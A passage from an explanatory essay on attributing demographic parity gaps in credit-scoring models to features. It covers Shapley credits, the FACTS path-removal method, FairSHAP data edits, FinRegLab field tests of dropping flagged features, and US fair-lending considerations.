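For the other direction, suppose everyone has two independent numbers, a and b. The number a is spread evenly between −3 and −1, and b follows a normal distribution with an average of 2. In group 1, the first feature records a and the second records b. In group 0, it is the other way round. The model adds the two features, so everyone's prediction is a + b and the groups' predictions have the same distribution. The credits do not. Both features average zero over the two groups combined, so in a linear model with marginal values each person's credit for a feature is simply its value. The first feature's credit averages −2 in group 1 and 2 in group 0, and the second feature's does the opposite. Their shares of the gap are −4 and 4, and the gap is zero.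 (The thesis centres the credits differently and gets smaller differences, but its conclusion is the same.)

An auditor who tried to "repair" either feature in this model would create a gap where none existed. For example, replacing the first feature's values with their average would produce a gap of 4.

The result matters less for the gap in average predictions. If every feature's credits have the same distribution in both groups, their averages are equal, so every share is zero and so is the average gap. If the joint distribution of all the credits is also the same in both groups, which is what the equal-treatment test checks, the predictions have the same distribution and full parity holds, because a prediction is the sum of a person's credits plus a constant.

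The sensitive attribute's own credit is an even weaker guide, because it can be zero when approval rates differ between groups. In another of Mougan Navarro's examples, X₁ takes the values 1, −1, 2 and −2 equally often, and the sensitive attribute is its square, which is 1 for one group and 4 for the other. If the model is 0.5 + 0.2·X₁, its predictions are 0.3 and 0.7 for the first group and 0.1 and 0.9 for the second. The sensitive attribute gets zero credit with the marginal value function because the model does not use it, and with the conditional one because both groups have an average prediction of 0.5. But a lender with a cut-off of 0.8 would approve half of the second group and nobody in the first.

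### Removing paths

Paths give a more direct link between credit and action, because Pan and colleagues turn their path method, FACTS, into a way to change the model. For each path, they know its contribution to the gap and its contribution to accuracy. They look for the set of paths T that minimises

−(sum of the accuracy contributions in T) + λ × |sum of the gap contributions in T|,

where λ sets how much the gap matters relative to accuracy. The algorithm starts with all paths, removes one at a time, and keeps the best set it finds along the way. A removed path stays switched off, so it carries a randomly drawn group.

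In the lender's additive model, removing a path lowers the gap by exactly that path's contribution.

On the health survey, the algorithm kept every path when λ was 0 and none when λ was 1. Pan and colleagues report that it kept two when λ was 0.1. The direct path through economic status contributes 0.0324 to the gap, and the path through blood cells contributes −0.0082. The second path adds less than 0.0001 to accuracy, but the algorithm kept it because it offsets about a quarter of the first path's contribution, leaving a gap of 0.0242. Pan and colleagues call this result odd and attribute it to treating disparity as a single number. It resembles the simulated lender whose two errors cancelled on average, except that here the algorithm selects for the offset.

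The published contributions do not fully explain the choice of the two paths. With λ = 0.1, these paths score −0.0015 on the formula above, and adding the paths through blood protein and from economic status to sedimentation rate would improve the score to −0.0045. The selection may have used estimates other than the published averages, or one of the figures may be a misprint, but in either case the formula gives better scores to paths that cancel.

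Path removal did better than two established methods for training fair models on the survey and the COMPAS court records, and about as well on the census data. There, removing the dominant path, which runs directly through marital status, noticeably reduced both the gap and accuracy. Path removal has the advantage that anyone can see what changed from the list of removed paths, whereas the other two methods produce a new model without such a list.

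A lender may not be able to use it, though. To work out which job someone would have had in a randomly drawn group, the method needs the person's actual group. According to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), US fair-lending law generally prohibits underwriting models from using race or gender.

### Changing the training data

Bian (2025), in *FairSHAP*, uses Shapley values to decide which entries in the training data to change. The method first splits the data by the sensitive attribute and matches each person with the most similar person in the other group who had the same outcome. It then calculates Shapley values for

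|f(other features, A = 0) − f(other features, A = 1)|,

the amount by which a person's prediction changes when only the sensitive attribute changes. If a feature's credit for this amount is at least 0.05, the method replaces the person's value with the matched person's value. The last step is to train a new model on the altered data.

These Shapley values divide a measure of individual fairness, not the demographic parity gap, but Bian also reports the effect on the gap. All the models use XGBoost, and the figures are averages over five splits of the data.

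| Data and sensitive attribute | Original gap | Sensitive attribute dropped | FairSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census, sex | 0.181 | 0.177 | 0.156 |
| Adult census, race | 0.103 | 0.097 | 0.085 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.155 | 0.108 | 0.133 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.144 | 0.207 | 0.134 |
| German credit, sex | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.030 |
| Credit card default, sex | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.031 |

FairSHAP reduced the gap in every row but never closed it. The clearest improvement is for sex in the Adult data, where the gap fell by 14% after the method changed only 0.12% of the training data. Accuracy fell from 87.2% to 86.9%. The reductions for German credit and for race in COMPAS are smaller than the variation between splits.

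Bian also tested whether the Shapley values were needed. A version that matched people in the same way but chose at random which entries to change left a gap of 0.182 on the Adult dataset, so the choice of entries mattered there.

Dropping the sensitive attribute had less consistent effects. It barely changed the gap between the sexes in the Adult data, as Begley and colleagues had found, but it worked better than FairSHAP for sex in COMPAS and in the credit card data. For race in COMPAS, it widened the gap by more than 40%, perhaps because the original model used race to offset some of the influence of other features. For the lender's third action, this would mean that race has a negative credit when it enters last.

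FairSHAP would not help the lender in the running example. The lender's model does not use the group as an input, so changing the group never changes a prediction and every Shapley value is zero. FairSHAP would therefore leave the data unchanged and the gap at 0.24. Bian proves that the gap cannot exceed the individual measure plus the distance between the two groups' feature distributions, but that distance is 0.4 for this lender, so the bound is larger than the actual gap.

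### What happened when lenders' models lost their flagged features

The best field evidence comes from a study of consumer lending by FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, and Stanford researchers. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, describe underwriting models trained on credit-bureau records of a representative sample of US consumers from 2009 to 2017. Seven technology companies took part, and the research team added open-source tools. Each tool listed the features it identified as driving the difference between minority and other applicants.

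Most of the tools combined a feature's importance to the model, often measured with SHAP, with its correlation with minority status, so none of the tests compares independent with asymmetric shares of the gap. But the tests show what happens when someone acts on a list of flagged features, and they distinguish between the same actions as the lender's example.

In the first test, the researchers reweighted the applicants so that a flagged feature had the same distribution in both groups. They then measured the adverse impact ratio, which is the minority approval rate divided by the approval rate of other applicants and equals 1 when the rates are equal. Equalising one flagged feature raised the ratio by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the type of model. Equalising the top three raised it by 23 to 33 points. For the XGBoost model, equalising one flagged feature raised the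 ratio by 12 points, compared with 4 points for a randomly chosen feature.

These are large effects, but reweighting one feature also changes everything correlated with it. Blattner and Spiess note that a sample with more bankrupt applicants will also contain more people with a history of default. In the lender's example, reweighting the applicants to equalise jobs removes the whole gap of 0.24. Reweighting them to equalise savings removes 0.115, more than the 0.08 that a savings programme would remove, because applicants with savings are also more likely to have jobs. The test therefore measures how much of the gap a feature and its correlates account for together, not how much a programme aimed at that feature would remove.

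The second test changed ten flagged features directly and left the others alone. For the logistic regression, the average ratio rose from 0.57 to 0.84. For the XGBoost model, it fell from 0.63 to 0.51, and only 4% of the lists led to an improvement. The difference in average predictions usually shrank, even for XGBoost, so the same change could bring the groups' average predictions closer while widening the gap in their approval rates. One difficulty is that in a complex model, raising a feature's value may help some minority applicants and hurt others.

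Two of the participants' proposals for fairer models were to drop the features most closely related to the disparities. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in a shorter paper also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, report that this did not produce less discriminatory models and often made the predictions much worse. Similarly, dropping savings from the lender's model makes it less accurate and removes none of the gap. Some models in the study had hundreds of features, many of them correlated, so a new model could use other features in place of the ones dropped.

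Automated searches did better. One method trained the model to minimise both prediction errors and group differences, and varied the weight on each to produce a range of models. Another tried many combinations of features and settings without using group membership, leaving a separate team to compare the results. Neither requires knowing which feature caused the original gap. Blattner and Spiess suggest that these methods worked better because they consider more features and account for fairness from the start.

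The evidence against dropping features is limited. Only two proposals relied on dropping features, and they chose different ones. The data provider had masked the features' descriptions, so nobody could use knowledge of lending to pick a better set. The models had also been tested and revised less than those lenders use. Still, the result is what one would expect from the arithmetic when features are correlated, and it contradicts the traditional approach to compliance, in which lenders look for the features that drive a disparity and try leaving them out.

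### Whether the lender may use the feature

Even with a reliable forecast of what each action would do, the lender still has to decide whether it should take it. Suppose X₂ recorded whether an applicant plays golf, with the same frequencies and the same coefficient as savings. Every method would give golf the same credit it gave savings. The lender could defend using savings as a sign that someone can repay, but would struggle to defend using golf. That defence depends on what the feature means and why the groups differ on it, and the credits don't reflect either because they are calculated only from the numbers.

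Under US rules, as FinRegLab summarised them in 2023, a lender may not use a neutral criterion that disproportionately harms a protected group unless the criterion serves a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet. A feature's share of the gap describes part of the harm but not the business need. To find out whether a less harmful model could meet that need, the lender has to look for one.

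Grabowicz and colleagues note that statutes usually name the attributes that must not influence a decision, but courts and regulators judge the use of related features case by case. They cite graduate admissions at Berkeley. Women were admitted less often than men but had applied to departments with lower admission rates, and the process was judged legal. Department choice was in effect a resolving variable, but someone had to decide that before any method could treat it as one.

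Approving a feature does not settle how heavily the model may rely on it. A lender might have a good reason to consider zip codes, such as their effect on the value of a property used as security. If the model then gives zip code extra weight because it also reveals race, the approved feature becomes a means of discrimination. Grabowicz and colleagues argue that path methods that declare some routes fair have the same weakness unless they limit how much influence can pass along those routes.

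The lender also cannot rely on accuracy to identify the legitimate part. In the example of the discriminating clerks, zip code helps to predict past interest rates only because the clerks charged people differently by race. If the lender compared each feature's contribution to accuracy with its contribution to the gap, that help would count in favour of keeping zip code.
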